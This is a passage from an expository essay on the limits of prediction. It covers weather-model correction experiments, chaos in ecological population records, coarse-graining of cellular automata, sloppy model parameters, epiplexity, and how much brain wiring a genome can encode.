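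Could forecasters learn the corrections from past cases and apply them in advance? The results so far are discouraging. The corrections lose most of their resemblance to one another within a day or two, so yesterday's says little about today's. Adding the average correction to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%. The corrections also make up for faults in GraphCast itself. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. (Pangu-Weather can use only part of the adjusted information, which explains some of the difference.)

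Vonich and Hakim argue that if some starting state leads to a good forecast a month ahead, the large patterns of the atmosphere must be predictable at least that far, and small-scale errors may matter less than Lorenz thought. They don't claim to have a method for real forecasts. Their argument is serious because they checked the forecasts against a reconstruction of the real weather, not another run of the model. But a small change to the starting state may imitate the later effect of storms that GraphCast can't represent. In that case, even exact measurements on the first day would not have shown that the change was needed.

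One of their own results also fits the conventional limit rather well. Forecasts fitted to only 14 days of weather stayed better than the unadjusted ones until about day 30, some 16 days after the last weather used to fit them.

### Chaos in living populations

Weather forecasters have equations and a dense network of instruments, but ecologists often have only one number a year, such as a count of birds, and must work out from that record alone whether the population is chaotic. For decades, populations seemed almost never to be chaotic. One earlier survey found chaos in only one of 634 records.

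In *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022) suspected that the methods of earlier surveys were at fault. Most of those surveys used models in which a population's next count depends only on its present one, with the effects of predators, food and weather treated as noise. Rogers and colleagues instead predicted each count from several earlier ones, which carry indirect information about those influences. From the fitted rules they estimated the Lyapunov exponent, which is positive if small differences between starting states grow. The ecologist Aaron King called this "a more sensible way" to look for chaos in Quanta Magazine (2022).

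They first tested six methods on simulated populations whose behaviour they knew, and discarded three that misclassified more than half of either the chaotic or the non-chaotic cases. They then applied the other three to 172 field records of between 30 and 197 counts each. The most reliable method classified 34% of the records as chaotic, and the other two 41% and 51%. When they restricted the most reliable method to using one earlier count, it classified only 9.9% as chaotic, which explains much of the older results.

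| Group | Share of records classified as chaotic |
|---|---|
| Phytoplankton | 81% |
| Zooplankton | 77% |
| Insects | 43% |
| Bony fishes | 29% |
| Birds | 18% |
| Mammals | 16% |

The 34% could be too low or too high. In the simulations, the method missed 29% of chaotic populations and wrongly classified 4% of the others as chaotic, so it probably undercounts. But 33 of the 34 plankton records come from one place and may partly reflect the same events. Counting places instead of records, 12 of 57 were chaotic, or 21%. It is safe to conclude that chaos is not rare, but these records can't give a precise share for nature as a whole, especially since most of them are of birds and mammals, which make up less than 1% of species.

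Among the chaotic populations, λ fell with body mass M roughly as M^(−1/6). The horizon formula therefore implies that a species a million times heavier than another should be predictable for about ten times as long, if both are counted equally well. The chaotic records were somewhat more predictable one step ahead than the others, because a chaotic population follows a rule that is useful for prediction until the errors have grown.

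### What stays predictable

A forecaster can often still predict a chaotic system's statistics beyond the horizon. Under the doubling rule, almost every starting number leads to a sequence that spends half its time below one half. The size of the initial error does not affect this fraction. Likewise, a town's records show how often it rains at a given time of year, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular date three months away.

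Heninger and Johnson note two kinds of chaos for which even statistical forecasts fail. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics drift unpredictably. In a multistable system, the starting state decides which of several patterns of behaviour the system follows, so a forecaster who can't tell which pattern it will be doesn't know which statistics to use.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that machine-learned climate models trained on coarse-grained output from detailed simulations closely reproduce key climate statistics of those simulations. They also cite simplified experiments in which models that lacked some of the system's variables responded incorrectly to external forcing. A model that correctly reproduces how often it rains in today's climate can therefore still be wrong about rainfall in a warmer one.

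## How leaving out detail can make prediction possible again

A climate model leaves out individual clouds, and the gas law leaves out individual molecules. Such descriptions often work well, but usually nobody can prove that the missing detail won't matter. Such a proof is possible for some cellular automata. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld used these automata to study whether a system that seems irreducible cell by cell can follow a simple rule on a larger scale.

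### From cells to blocks

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, start from an automaton A and look for a coarser automaton B that keeps track of it. They cut the row into blocks of N cells and choose a projection, a table that turns each possible block into a single new cell. Then they run A for N steps, during which only a block's own cells and those of its two neighbouring blocks can affect it. The projection works if, for every starting row,

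project(row after N steps of A) = one step of B applied to project(row)

Running the full system and then discarding detail must give the same result as discarding the detail first and then running the coarse rule. If this holds for one coarse step, it holds for any number. With blocks of N cells, the coarse system has 1/N as many cells and takes 1/N as many steps, so with blocks of ten it needs a hundredth of the updates.

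Rule 128 is a simple example. It makes a cell black exactly when the cell and both its neighbours are black. Suppose we group the cells into pairs and replace each pair with one coarse cell, which is black exactly when both cells in the pair are black. A pair's state two steps later depends on six cells, which are the pair itself and the pairs on either side. Its left cell will be black exactly when the first five of the six are black, and its right cell exactly when the last five are. Both will therefore be black only when all six are, which means that all three coarse cells are black. The coarse cells therefore also follow rule 128, with each coarse step covering two original steps.

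One projection that fails makes the new cell black if at least one cell in the block is black. The rows 01 11 11 and 01 01 01 then both become three black cells. But after two steps, the middle block is 01 in the first row, which becomes black, and 00 in the second, which becomes white. No coarse rule can give both results for the same three cells.

Rule 146 is more interesting because its patterns look random. A cell becomes black when its neighbourhood is 001, 100 or 111, and otherwise becomes white. Three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row. Adjacent neighbourhoods overlap, so 001 would have to be followed by a neighbourhood beginning with 01, and none of the three does. 100 can be followed only by 001, so it is ruled out too, which leaves only 111. By the same reasoning, three black cells in a row can exist after three steps only if there were nine in a row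 at the start. If each block of three cells is replaced by a single cell that is black only when all three are black, then three steps of rule 146 become one step of rule 128.

The coarse version has a shortcut for prediction, but none is known for rule 146 itself. A coarse cell is black after t coarse steps exactly when it and its t nearest neighbours on each side were black at the start. But if each cell in the starting row is equally likely to be black or white, the forecast soon becomes rather uninformative, because the coarse row turns almost entirely white while the real pattern remains complicated. A block of three starts black with probability 1/8, and the chance that it is still black after two coarse steps (six steps of rule 146) is (1/8)⁵, or 1 in 32,768.

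### How much the coarse rules keep

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules (those with two colours in which a cell's next colour depends only on itself and its nearest neighbours). They failed to coarse-grain the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of these four with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both.

They suspected that they had run out of computing power. There are 65,536 ways to project blocks of four cells onto two colours, but about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways for blocks of seven. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) devised a search that discards bad projections early, which let a laptop check every pair of elementary rules for blocks of up to seven cells. Song and Grochow found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for the 16 rules that still lacked one. They also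 had no way to prove that a rule can't be coarse-grained at any block size, so it remained unknown whether rule 30 can be.

The coarse rules differ greatly in how much they keep, as a few examples from Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), show:

| Rule | Cells per block | Coarse version | What it keeps |
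|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 3 | Rule 128 | Which blocks are entirely black |
| 105 | 2 | Rule 150 | Whether the two cells match |
| 184 | 2 | A three-colour automaton | How many cells are black |
| 110 | 5 | Rule 0 | Whether the block is 01010 |
| 110 | 6 | A 63-colour automaton | Almost everything |

Rule 184 is a crude model of traffic on a one-lane road. A black cell is a car, which moves right if the next cell is empty. The coarse version gives the number of cars in each block, which shows where the jams are without giving each car's position. Forecasters would like to have this kind of coarse-graining, but rule 184 is simple even without it.

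The results for rule 110, which is universal, are less encouraging. Its update can never produce the pattern 01010, so no block of five cells matches that pattern after the first step. If we make the new cell black for 01010 and white for everything else, the coarse row turns white and stays white, which is rule 0. This forecast is correct forever, but we learn from it only that 01010 won't appear. The other coarse versions of rule 110 keep too much detail to be simple. With blocks of six, only two of the 64 possible blocks can be merged, and even with blocks of twelve the number of colours falls by just 28%.

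Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, write that rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable" when coarse-grained, which makes the result sound more useful than it is. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call the transition to rule 0 trivial. They found a better example in a 14-colour universal automaton. Its designers had left part of its rule table blank, and when Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the blanks with "stay the same", they could reduce it to a four-colour automaton in which nothing ever changes. The coarse version shows where three kinds of lasting structure sit and leaves out the rest. So a universal system can have a simple but nontrivial coarse description, at least if part of its rule table can be chosen to make that possible.

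Merging colours in rule 110 loses only what Israeli and Goldenfeld call irrelevant detail, because swapping one merged block for the other makes no difference to the long-run pattern. The step from rule 146 to rule 128 discards detail that greatly affects the system but not the answer to the question about black blocks. Changing a single cell in rule 146 can alter an area of the pattern that keeps widening forever, yet the coarse row stays the same. One can replace a complicated rule with a simple one only by discarding detail of this second kind.

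Israeli and Goldenfeld expect nearly every automaton to allow some coarse-graining at a large enough scale. The small table of the original rule determines the entire, enormous update table for large blocks, so the large table has many regularities that a projection can use. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules can be projected onto two colours, compared with about one in 16 million four-colour automata chosen at random. These figures support the expectation but don't prove it, and a coarse rule may be as trivial as rule 0.

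The method is also stricter than most forecasters need, because the coarse rule has to be right for every starting row. The gas law doesn't meet that standard, since it is approximate and fails for special arrangements of molecules that almost never occur. Good statistical forecasts can still be possible for a system with no exact coarse-graining, and rule 30 may be such a system.

### Constants that hardly matter

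A modeller may be able to do without accurate values for a model's constants, as well as detail about the system's state. A model of the chemical signals in a cell can contain dozens of constants, such as reaction rates, and most of them are unmeasured. Useful predictions often require far less than accurate values for all of them.

Suppose we start with equal amounts of two substances that each decay at a rate of 1 per hour, and we can measure only their total. If both rates are 10% higher, the total after an hour is about 9.5% lower. If one rate is 10% higher and the other 10% lower, the total changes by only 0.5%. The total therefore depends much more on the sum of the rates than on their difference. Physicists call a combination like the sum "stiff" and one like the difference "sloppy".

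To find these combinations in a larger model, let xᵢ be a small change in the logarithm of the i-th constant, and let C be the average squared change that results in the model's outputs. For small changes,

C ≈ ½ Σ Hᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of constants. The eigenvectors of the matrix H are combinations of constants that affect the outputs independently, and each eigenvalue λ measures how strongly. Moving a distance d along an eigenvector changes C by ½λd². If one eigenvalue is a million times smaller than another, we can move a thousand times further along its combination before the outputs change by the same amount.

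Gutenkunst and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, calculated these eigenvalues for 17 published models. In every model they spanned many powers of ten, with a few stiff combinations and many sloppy ones. Fitting such a model to data leaves most of its individual constants very uncertain, but the fitted model can still predict well because the data constrain the stiff combinations.

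Measuring the constants one at a time is inefficient. In the example, if we overestimate both rates by 10%, the errors add up along the stiff combination and spoil the forecast. Fitting the model to a few measurements of the total would determine the sum of the rates directly. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that, for a model of growth-factor signalling with 48 constants, separate measurements would have to be extremely precise and cover nearly every constant to give useful predictions.

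Machta and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, connected sloppiness with coarse-graining. In one of their models, particles hop along a line, and a separate constant sets how often they make hops of each length. After a single hop, an observer can see the effect of every constant. After many hops, the particles spread out in a bell curve whose centre and width depend only on the mean and variance of the hops. Other combinations of the constants have almost no visible effect. The same thing happened in a standard model of a magnet when they viewed it at increasingly coarse scales.

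However, a constant is sloppy only for particular outputs. Without one of the two decaying substances, the total depends on a single rate, which the earlier fit may have left poorly known. A biologist who fits a model to healthy cells and then uses it to predict the effect of a drug could have the same problem. The 17 models are also evidence about how biologists write models, which is only indirect evidence about cells.

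### Does irreducible mean unpredictable?

The philosophers Mark Bedau and Philippe Huneman use computational irreducibility to define emergence. Roughly, a feature of a system is emergent if nobody, however clever, could derive it except by simulating the system. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that irreducibility cannot support this definition, because it rules out only predictions that meet the very highest standards.

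He considers what irreducibility might mean and finds that each meaning leaves room for prediction. If it means that the halting problem applies, then no single method works for every case, but many methods may each work for a large class of cases. If it means that no method scales better, this rules out faster methods only in the long run, and a method whose work grows exponentially can still be faster for the first ten steps. If it means that the exact answer is intractable, a good approximation may be quick to find, as it often is for seating plans and evolutionary trees.

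Actual forecasts are never perfect, but we can still rank them. Meteorologists use measures such as the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Tabatabaei Ghomi imagines two forecasters who each call six out of ten rainy days correctly. The one who is always 60% confident scores 0.48, and the one who is always 90% confident scores 0.66. The second forecaster does worse than an uninformative forecast of 50% every day, which would score 0.5.

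This is a problem for Bedau and Huneman however they define "unpredictable". If it means "not perfectly predictable", every natural process is unpredictable, so the word doesn't set any of them apart. If it means what scientists ordinarily mean, an irreducible process isn't necessarily unpredictable.

I think this is right, but it establishes only that a good approximation may exist, and somebody still has to find it. Tabatabaei Ghomi goes too far when he writes that irreducibility disappears under coarse-graining however we define it. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton whose cells each hold a letter and a digit, where the letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128. Keeping only the digits gives a simple system, but keeping only the letters, which also discards half the detail, leaves rule 110.

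Another objection is that some useful questions depend on fine detail. If someone uses rule 110 as a computer, the answer they want may depend on whether one small structure appears. A forecast that gets 99% of the cells right doesn't help if it misses that structure. Such a forecast is even less useful for determining whether a row contains an even number of black cells, since one wrong cell reverses the answer. Accepting less accuracy helps with predicting averages and totals, but it does little for a yes-or-no question that depends on every cell.

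Computational limits can also rule out mediocre predictions. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string of digits. If it works as intended, no reasonably fast method can predict the next digit noticeably better than chance. The existence of such generators depends on an unproven assumption, which much of modern cryptography also relies on. So Tabatabaei Ghomi's conclusion holds for irreducibility but does not extend to every limit on computation.

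### Why a weaker observer may need a larger model

The output of a pseudorandom generator is simple to someone who has the seed and pure noise to everyone else. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of structure that takes the observer's computing power into account. Suppose the observer wants to describe some data X with a program P that assigns probabilities to the possible data and runs within a time limit T. The full description has two parts, the program itself and the information still needed to pick out the actual data. The best program P* is the one that minimises the total

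|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in binary digits, and the second term is the average number of further digits needed. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the structure this observer can extract. The second term, calculated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part that looks random to this observer.

Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that treats all outcomes as equally likely predicts them as well as any other. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little epiplexity and little entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any observer limited to polynomial time, pseudorandom strings, like coin tosses, have nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. Each pseudorandom string nevertheless has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program containing the generator and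 the seed can produce it.

Searching through all programs is impossible, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks and measuring how much the networks learn before they stop improving. In one experiment, the networks saw random rows of 64 cells and had to predict the rows 48 steps later. For rule 15, which is periodic, the networks soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. For rule 30, they made no progress. For rule 54, they kept improving as they got more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The failure on rule 30 is consistent with the long and so far unsuccessful search for a shortcut, but it is evidence only about networks of this kind and size.

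An observer with less computing power can need a larger model. With enough computing power to run the Game of Life, an observer needs only its rules, which fit in a few lines. An observer with less may still predict a good deal by learning which patterns stay still, which ones travel and how fast, and what happens when they collide, but that catalogue is much longer than the rules. Similarly, a chess player with unlimited computation could find the best move from the rules alone, whereas a real player needs to know about openings, tactics and the value of the pieces.

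Coarse-graining can also require a much larger rule. Rule 110 has a table of eight entries. Its 63-colour version takes fewer steps to run, but its table needs one entry for every combination of three colours, or about 250,000. A compact model only has to be small compared with the system it describes, so it may be much bigger than the rule that generates the system.

Finzi and colleagues use this to define emergence in a way that avoids some of the problems with Bedau's definition. They compare two observers, one with much more computing power than the other. A system is emergent in their sense if both observers need models of about equal size to predict a single step, but the weaker one needs a larger model to predict many steps, and this difference in size increases as the system grows. Because the definition compares two observers, it doesn't require anything to be unpredictable for everyone.

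Little has been proven about how large the gap can get. Under the usual cryptographic assumption, they show that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is a very slow rate. They conjecture that no general limit ties the size of the best model to the size of the program that produced the data.

An observer with less computation does not always need a larger model. One with too little to follow the moving patterns in the Game of Life would gain nothing from a catalogue of them and would do best with a short list of averages. An experiment with chess records also suggests this. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks to predict the moves and then the final position, and others to predict the final position and then the moves that led to it. The second task is harder, and the networks trained on it extracted more structure when they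 had enough computation. With little computation the difference disappeared, probably because both groups had learned only superficial regularities.

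## Whether genome size sets the complexity of a nervous system

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, a sequence written in four chemical letters. The human genome is far shorter than a list of the connections in a human brain. Some people have concluded that the brain must be simpler than it looks, and others that the genome can't contain the brain's design. To judge either conclusion, we need to know how much information a genome and a list of connections can hold.

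### Counting the bits

Each position in the text, called a base pair, has one of four values, so it holds at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs and can therefore hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. (Most cells carry two copies, one from each parent, but these are so alike that the second adds little.)

The complete map of the connections between the neurons of a nervous system is its connectome. For the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, Koulakov, in *Brain evolution as a machine learning algorithm*, assumes about 10¹⁰ neurons with 10⁴ connections, or synapses, each. To record a synapse, we have to name the neuron at its far end, and naming one neuron out of N takes log₂ N bits. The whole list then takes

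10¹⁰ × 10⁴ × log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 10¹⁴ × 33 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁵ bits

A list of the brain's synaptic connections would take up about 400 terabytes, or half a million times what the genome can hold. The genome has only about one bit for every 16,000 synapses, so it cannot contain the list. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) introduced the term "genomic bottleneck", which researchers now use for this mismatch.

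The roundworm *C. elegans* has a genome large enough to store a table of which of its neurons connect to which. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that this genome, with about 10⁸ base pairs, can hold 2 × 10⁸ bits. The worm has 302 neurons, so the table takes 302², or 91,204, bits. The genome has room for about 2,000 such tables, but this doesn't show that it actually contains one.

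### Why published estimates of the gap differ

Estimates of the human gap range from about a hundred thousand to more than a trillion. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (De Domenico, 2025) gives two estimates that differ by a factor of almost a million. The last column below shows each estimate divided by the same 6.2 billion bits.

| Source | What it counts | Bits | Multiple of the genome |
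|---|---|---|---|
| Shuvaev and colleagues | Connections of the cortex, at least | 10¹⁵ | 160,000 |
| Koulakov | List for the cortex | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | 500,000 |
| De Domenico | List for the whole brain | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 2 million |
| De Domenico | Table of all pairs in the whole brain | 10²² | 1.6 trillion |

The largest figure comes from a table with one bit for every pair among 10¹¹ neurons. A full bit per pair is necessary only if any two neurons are as likely to be connected as not, in which case the average neuron would have 50 billion partners. With 10¹⁴ connections, only one pair in 100 million is connected, so the table is almost entirely zeros and an efficient code can store it in about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits. De Domenico presents the table as the naive approach and then turns to a list of connections. His figure for the list corresponds to storing two 64-bit numbers per connection, although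 37 bits are enough to identify one neuron out of 10¹¹.

Counting the whole brain instead of just the cortex makes little difference. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) gives the whole brain 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The synapse count matches Koulakov's figure for the cortex, and the list of connections comes to 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits. Most of the remaining disagreement is rounding. Shuvaev and colleagues round the genome down to 10⁹ bits and put the gap at "5 to 6 orders of magnitude", while *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives at least six. A reasonable estimate is that the list is a few hundred thousand times the size of the genome, or somewhat more if it also records the strength of each synapse.

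Real neurons connect mostly to others nearby, which shortens a list of their connections, but not enough for it to fit in the genome. If every neuron's partners were among its nearest million neighbours, naming each partner would still take 20 bits instead of 33. Rules that cover many neurons at once shorten the description much more. Shuvaev and colleagues give the example "connect to your four nearest neighbors", which fixes the wiring of a grid of any size. For 10¹⁰ neurons, a list of those connections would take more than 10¹² bits. The 400 terabytes are therefore the length of a list of the cortex's connections, and the cortex's Kolmogorov complexity could be far lower. The bottleneck shows that the genome must work through such rules (described in the next section), but it doesn't show how complex the resulting brain is.

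### Giant genomes and ordinary brains

Genome size does not set the complexity of a nervous system, since animals with more DNA do not generally have more complex brains. Biologists call the amount of DNA in one set of an organism's chromosomes its C-value, and they call the poor match between C-values and the complexity of organisms the C-value paradox. Larger or more complex organisms often have no more DNA than smaller or simpler ones (Glazier, 2021, *Genome Size Covaries More Positively with Propagule Size than Adult Size*).

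Mueller, Cressler and colleagues (2023) report in *Metamorphosis Imposes Variable Constraints on Genome Expansion through Effects on Development* that genome size varies about 100,000-fold among eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Among vertebrates, lungfish and salamanders have the largest genomes, 3 to 40 times the size of ours. *Hellbender Genome Sequences Shed Light on Genomic Expansion* reports that salamander genomes range from 14 to 120 billion base pairs, so even the smallest is larger than the genome of any bird, mammal, reptile or frog. The largest could hold 30 gigabytes of data.

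The number of genes predicts a nervous system's complexity no better than the number of base pairs does. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and *C. elegans* has about as many, though its body has only a thousand or so cells.

Much of the extra DNA in large genomes consists of transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. Repetitive sequences make up 65.6% of the assembled genome of the axolotl, a salamander, according to *Investigation of the activity of transposable elements*. The paper also attributes the size of salamander genomes to slow loss of DNA and to long introns (parts of genes that the cell cuts out before making a protein). In frogs, transposable elements make up between 34.5% and 77% of the genome, depending on the species, according to *Anuran genome size evolution is driven by relatively recent retrotransposon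 activity*.

A repeat adds much less information than its length suggests. An element of 5,000 base pairs can hold up to 10,000 bits, but if the genome already contains it, a second copy can be described in fewer than a hundred bits by identifying the element and its position. Mutations then make the copies differ, and each difference lengthens the shortest description of the genome even if it has no effect on the animal. So the Kolmogorov complexity of a genome isn't a good measure of the instructions for a brain either, because a long stretch of random letters would raise it.

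### Larger cells and simpler brains in amphibians

In frogs and salamanders, a larger genome seems to make the brain simpler. Cell size correlates closely with genome size, and Roth, Blanke and Wake (1994), in *Cell size predicts morphological complexity in the brains of frogs and salamanders*, found that species with larger cells have a simpler tectum, the main visual centre of the amphibian brain.

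Roth and Walkowiak (2015), in *The Influence of Genome and Cell Size on Brain Morphology in Amphibians*, attribute the simpler brains of amphibians with large genomes to slower development. A cell with more DNA is larger, and tissue made of larger cells develops more slowly. Parts of the brain then stop developing before they reach the structure they had in the animal's ancestors, which biologists call secondary simplification. If this is right, the parts that develop last should be the most simplified. Roth and Walkowiak report that the cerebellum and the main auditory centre, which develop late, are more simplified than the tectum. The effect is also stronger in salamanders than in frogs, which have smaller genomes and cells.

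The simplification extends well beyond the visual system. *Paedomorphosis and simplification in the nervous system of salamanders*, by Roth, Nishikawa and colleagues, examined 23 features of the salamander nervous system and found that 19 had become simpler than in the animals' ancestors. But a simple-looking brain can still support demanding behaviour. *Genome size, secondary simplification, and the evolution of the brain in salamanders*, by Roth, Nishikawa and Wake, found the simplest visual systems in the bolitoglossines, salamanders that depend on sight and shoot out their tongues to catch prey. "Complexity" in these studies means how finely the brain divides into distinct parts and cell types, which is only loosely related to what the animal can do.

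Species differ in many ways besides genome size, so comparing them can't establish whether genome size causes the differences in their nervous systems. An experiment by Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Ploidy and neuron size impact nervous system development and function in Xenopus*, comes closer. They chilled freshly fertilised frog eggs so that each kept an extra set of its mother's chromosomes, which gave the tadpoles one and a half times the usual amount of DNA. The neurons grew to about one and a half times their normal volume, and the brains contained about a third fewer cells because the cells divided less. The tadpoles cruised more slowly than their normal siblings but swam faster when startled.

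The evidence therefore supports the first steps of the proposed mechanism, but the last step did not appear. The brains were only slightly larger, with normal shape and proportions, and the embryos developed at about the usual rate. This is a mild test, since salamander genomes differ in size by a factor of more than eight and have had millions of years to affect the brain.

The extra chromosomes added a lot of DNA but very little information, because they largely duplicated DNA that the tadpole already had. Gene activity in the brain stayed much the same, and Liu and colleagues attribute the changes to the size and shape of the neurons. In this case the amount of DNA affected the brain through its bulk, regardless of its sequence. Roth and Walkowiak suggest that the same can happen in evolution, where processes inside the genome may change the brain without selection for a different brain.

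### Kurzweil, Myers and the million lines of code

In August 2010, the press reported a talk in which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the genome to estimate how much software it would take to simulate a human brain. The biologist PZ Myers attacked the estimate in a widely read post. As quoted by Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, it went as follows:

1. The design of the brain is in the genome, which holds about 800 million bytes.
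2. Removing redundancy and compressing the rest leaves about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of that concerns the brain, which makes 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code.

The arithmetic in the second step is doubtful, because programs that compress DNA without loss still need well over one bit per base pair, which leaves hundreds of millions of bytes. Myers objected instead to the first step, writing, "The genome is not the program; it's the data." In his view, the genome holds a set of molecular tools with some conditional logic, and the brain arises as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings.

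Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He was arguing against people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He wrote that the genome limits the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment." He added that the brain is highly repetitive, and that one module of four neuron types occurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum.

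Myers, in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, answered that the size of a seed doesn't limit the complexity of the process it starts if later events add information. Similarly, we can't conclude from the number of transistors in an Intel processor that all the software written for it must be simple. He also pointed out that the brain's repeated parts aren't identical, since each pyramidal neuron (a common type in the cortex) has its own shape and connections.

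The neurologist Steven Novella sided mostly with Myers. In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), he objected that the brain never exists before it interacts with an environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to language.

### What a short genome limits

Kurzweil's claim about information is defensible if we state what else the embryo is given. Let B be a complete description of one brain and G the length of the genome in bits. Let E be everything else present at the start, including the fertilised egg and its surroundings, and let R be a record of every later chance event and every influence from outside. If a computer can in principle simulate the physics involved, then

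K(B | E, R) ≤ G + c

The left side is the length of the shortest program that produces B, given E and R as free inputs. The constant c is the length of a program that applies the laws of physics to the starting state. That program and the genome together produce the brain, so the shortest program can't be longer than the two combined.

Myers is right that later events can add information, but only if they bring in something from outside this description, such as chance or experience. Interactions between cells don't add information just because they are numerous and intricate. In the cellular automaton rule 30, many interactions between cells produce a pattern that still has a short description, unless the starting row needs a long one, as a record of coin tosses would.

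The processor analogy works for a person's memories and vocabulary, which come from outside as software does, but it works badly for abilities that animals inherit. Zador describes two species of deer mice that dig very different burrows. When mothers of one species raise young of the other, the young still dig like their biological parents.

Novella's examples show that the brain needs input from its environment, but it could need that input without getting much of its design from it. Children who grow up in very different places all develop a working visual cortex, so the details of what they see can't matter much for its general plan. Those details may still matter a great deal for individual synapses.

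Chance could add far more information to a brain than the genome contains. De Domenico notes that noise in development and gene activity makes the wiring impossible to predict from the genome. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses depended on one independent coin toss, the tosses would add 10¹⁴ bits, about 16,000 times the capacity of the genome. The shortest description of one adult brain may therefore be very long. But identical twins have different wiring and both have working brains, so much of this information probably makes little difference to how well a brain works. Myers distinguishes recreating a generic human brain from emulating Kurzweil's. The genome gives a useful limit only for the inherited part of the generic brain's design.

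For that part, Kurzweil is right that trillions of lines of code aren't needed. His figures imply 25 bytes per line, so even the uncompressed genome comes to only about 31 million lines.

He is wrong to treat this as an estimate of the software needed to simulate a brain. The limit applies to a program that starts with a fertilised egg and follows its chemistry until a brain has formed. Nobody knows a shortcut through that process, and a short program can take an impossibly long time to run. The limit also doesn't make the program easy to find or understand. There are 2²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 25 million bytes. Having the genome spares us that search, but we still have to learn what its parts do. Myers gives the example of RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids that helps control cell growth. Biologists learned its function by experimenting on cells because they couldn't read it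 from the sequence.

Engineers who wanted to simulate a brain would presumably leave out the embryo and most of the chemistry and model the adult neurons directly. Their program would be different from the genome, and the genome's length would not limit how long it could be. It might be shorter, because it could ignore much of what the genome is for, or much longer, because, as Finzi and colleagues argue, an observer with less computing power can need a larger model.

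## How development builds a large brain from a small genome

The human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. It can instead encode rules that each determine many connections, and such a rule need not get longer as the brain gets bigger.

### Rules in place of a list

The simplest wiring rule connects each neuron to its nearest neighbours. Shuvaev and colleagues also describe a slightly richer rule, in which each neuron has one of two colours and connects only to neighbours of the opposite colour. In a real brain, molecules on the cell surface could serve as the colours. If each neuron either has or lacks each of ten such molecules, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible types of neuron. A table recording whether each type connects to each other type has about a million entries, whether the brain contains a thousand neurons or ten billion.

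Repeating a module saves even more. Many brain regions consist of similar columns of cells. Listing the connections in a hypothetical module of 1,000 neurons, each with 100 internal connections, would take about a million bits (1,000 × 100 × 10 bits), or one part in 6,000 of what the human genome can hold. Ten million copies would contain as many neurons as the cortex, and the only extra information needed would be the number of copies. Connections between modules would need separate rules.

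These savings depend on each neuron already having the right surface molecules in the right place. Hassan and Hiesinger (2015) point out in *Beyond Molecular Codes* that a molecular code precise enough to specify every connection would be about as complex as the wiring diagram it is supposed to explain. They think many of the molecules that seem to act as addresses do something simpler.

A good example is Dscam1, a surface protein that comes in thousands of versions in fruit flies. Each neuron makes an unpredictable set of versions, so they would be useless as address labels. Instead, branches with matching sets repel each other. Since two neurons rarely make the same set, a neuron's own branches spread apart but can still cross the branches of other neurons. The genome doesn't have to specify which neuron gets which versions.

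Rules like this can produce specific connections even if neurons form synapses with whatever they touch, as they largely seem to. A neuron with no other partner, for example, will form synapses with itself. Hassan and Hiesinger describe a thought experiment in which axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's outgoing signals, grow into a block of tissue towards the branches of other neurons. If axons stop when they touch each other, each stays in its own column. If they also stop when they touch the receiving branches, all the synapses form in one layer. The columns blur without the first rule, and the layer blurs without the second. Hassan and Hiesinger also report a computer model of the fly's visual system in which three simple rules account for how some 5,000 axon tips find their targets.

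Hassan and Hiesinger acknowledge that some connections seem to depend on matching molecules. In the fly's smell system, certain proteins appear to pair the right neurons, but only at a late stage, when few candidates remain.

Many of these processes involve chance, which affects what we can predict. When some cells divide, signals between the two daughter cells ensure that one becomes type A and the other type B. We can reliably predict that there will be one of each, but not which daughter will become which type.

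### How a cell could inherit its position

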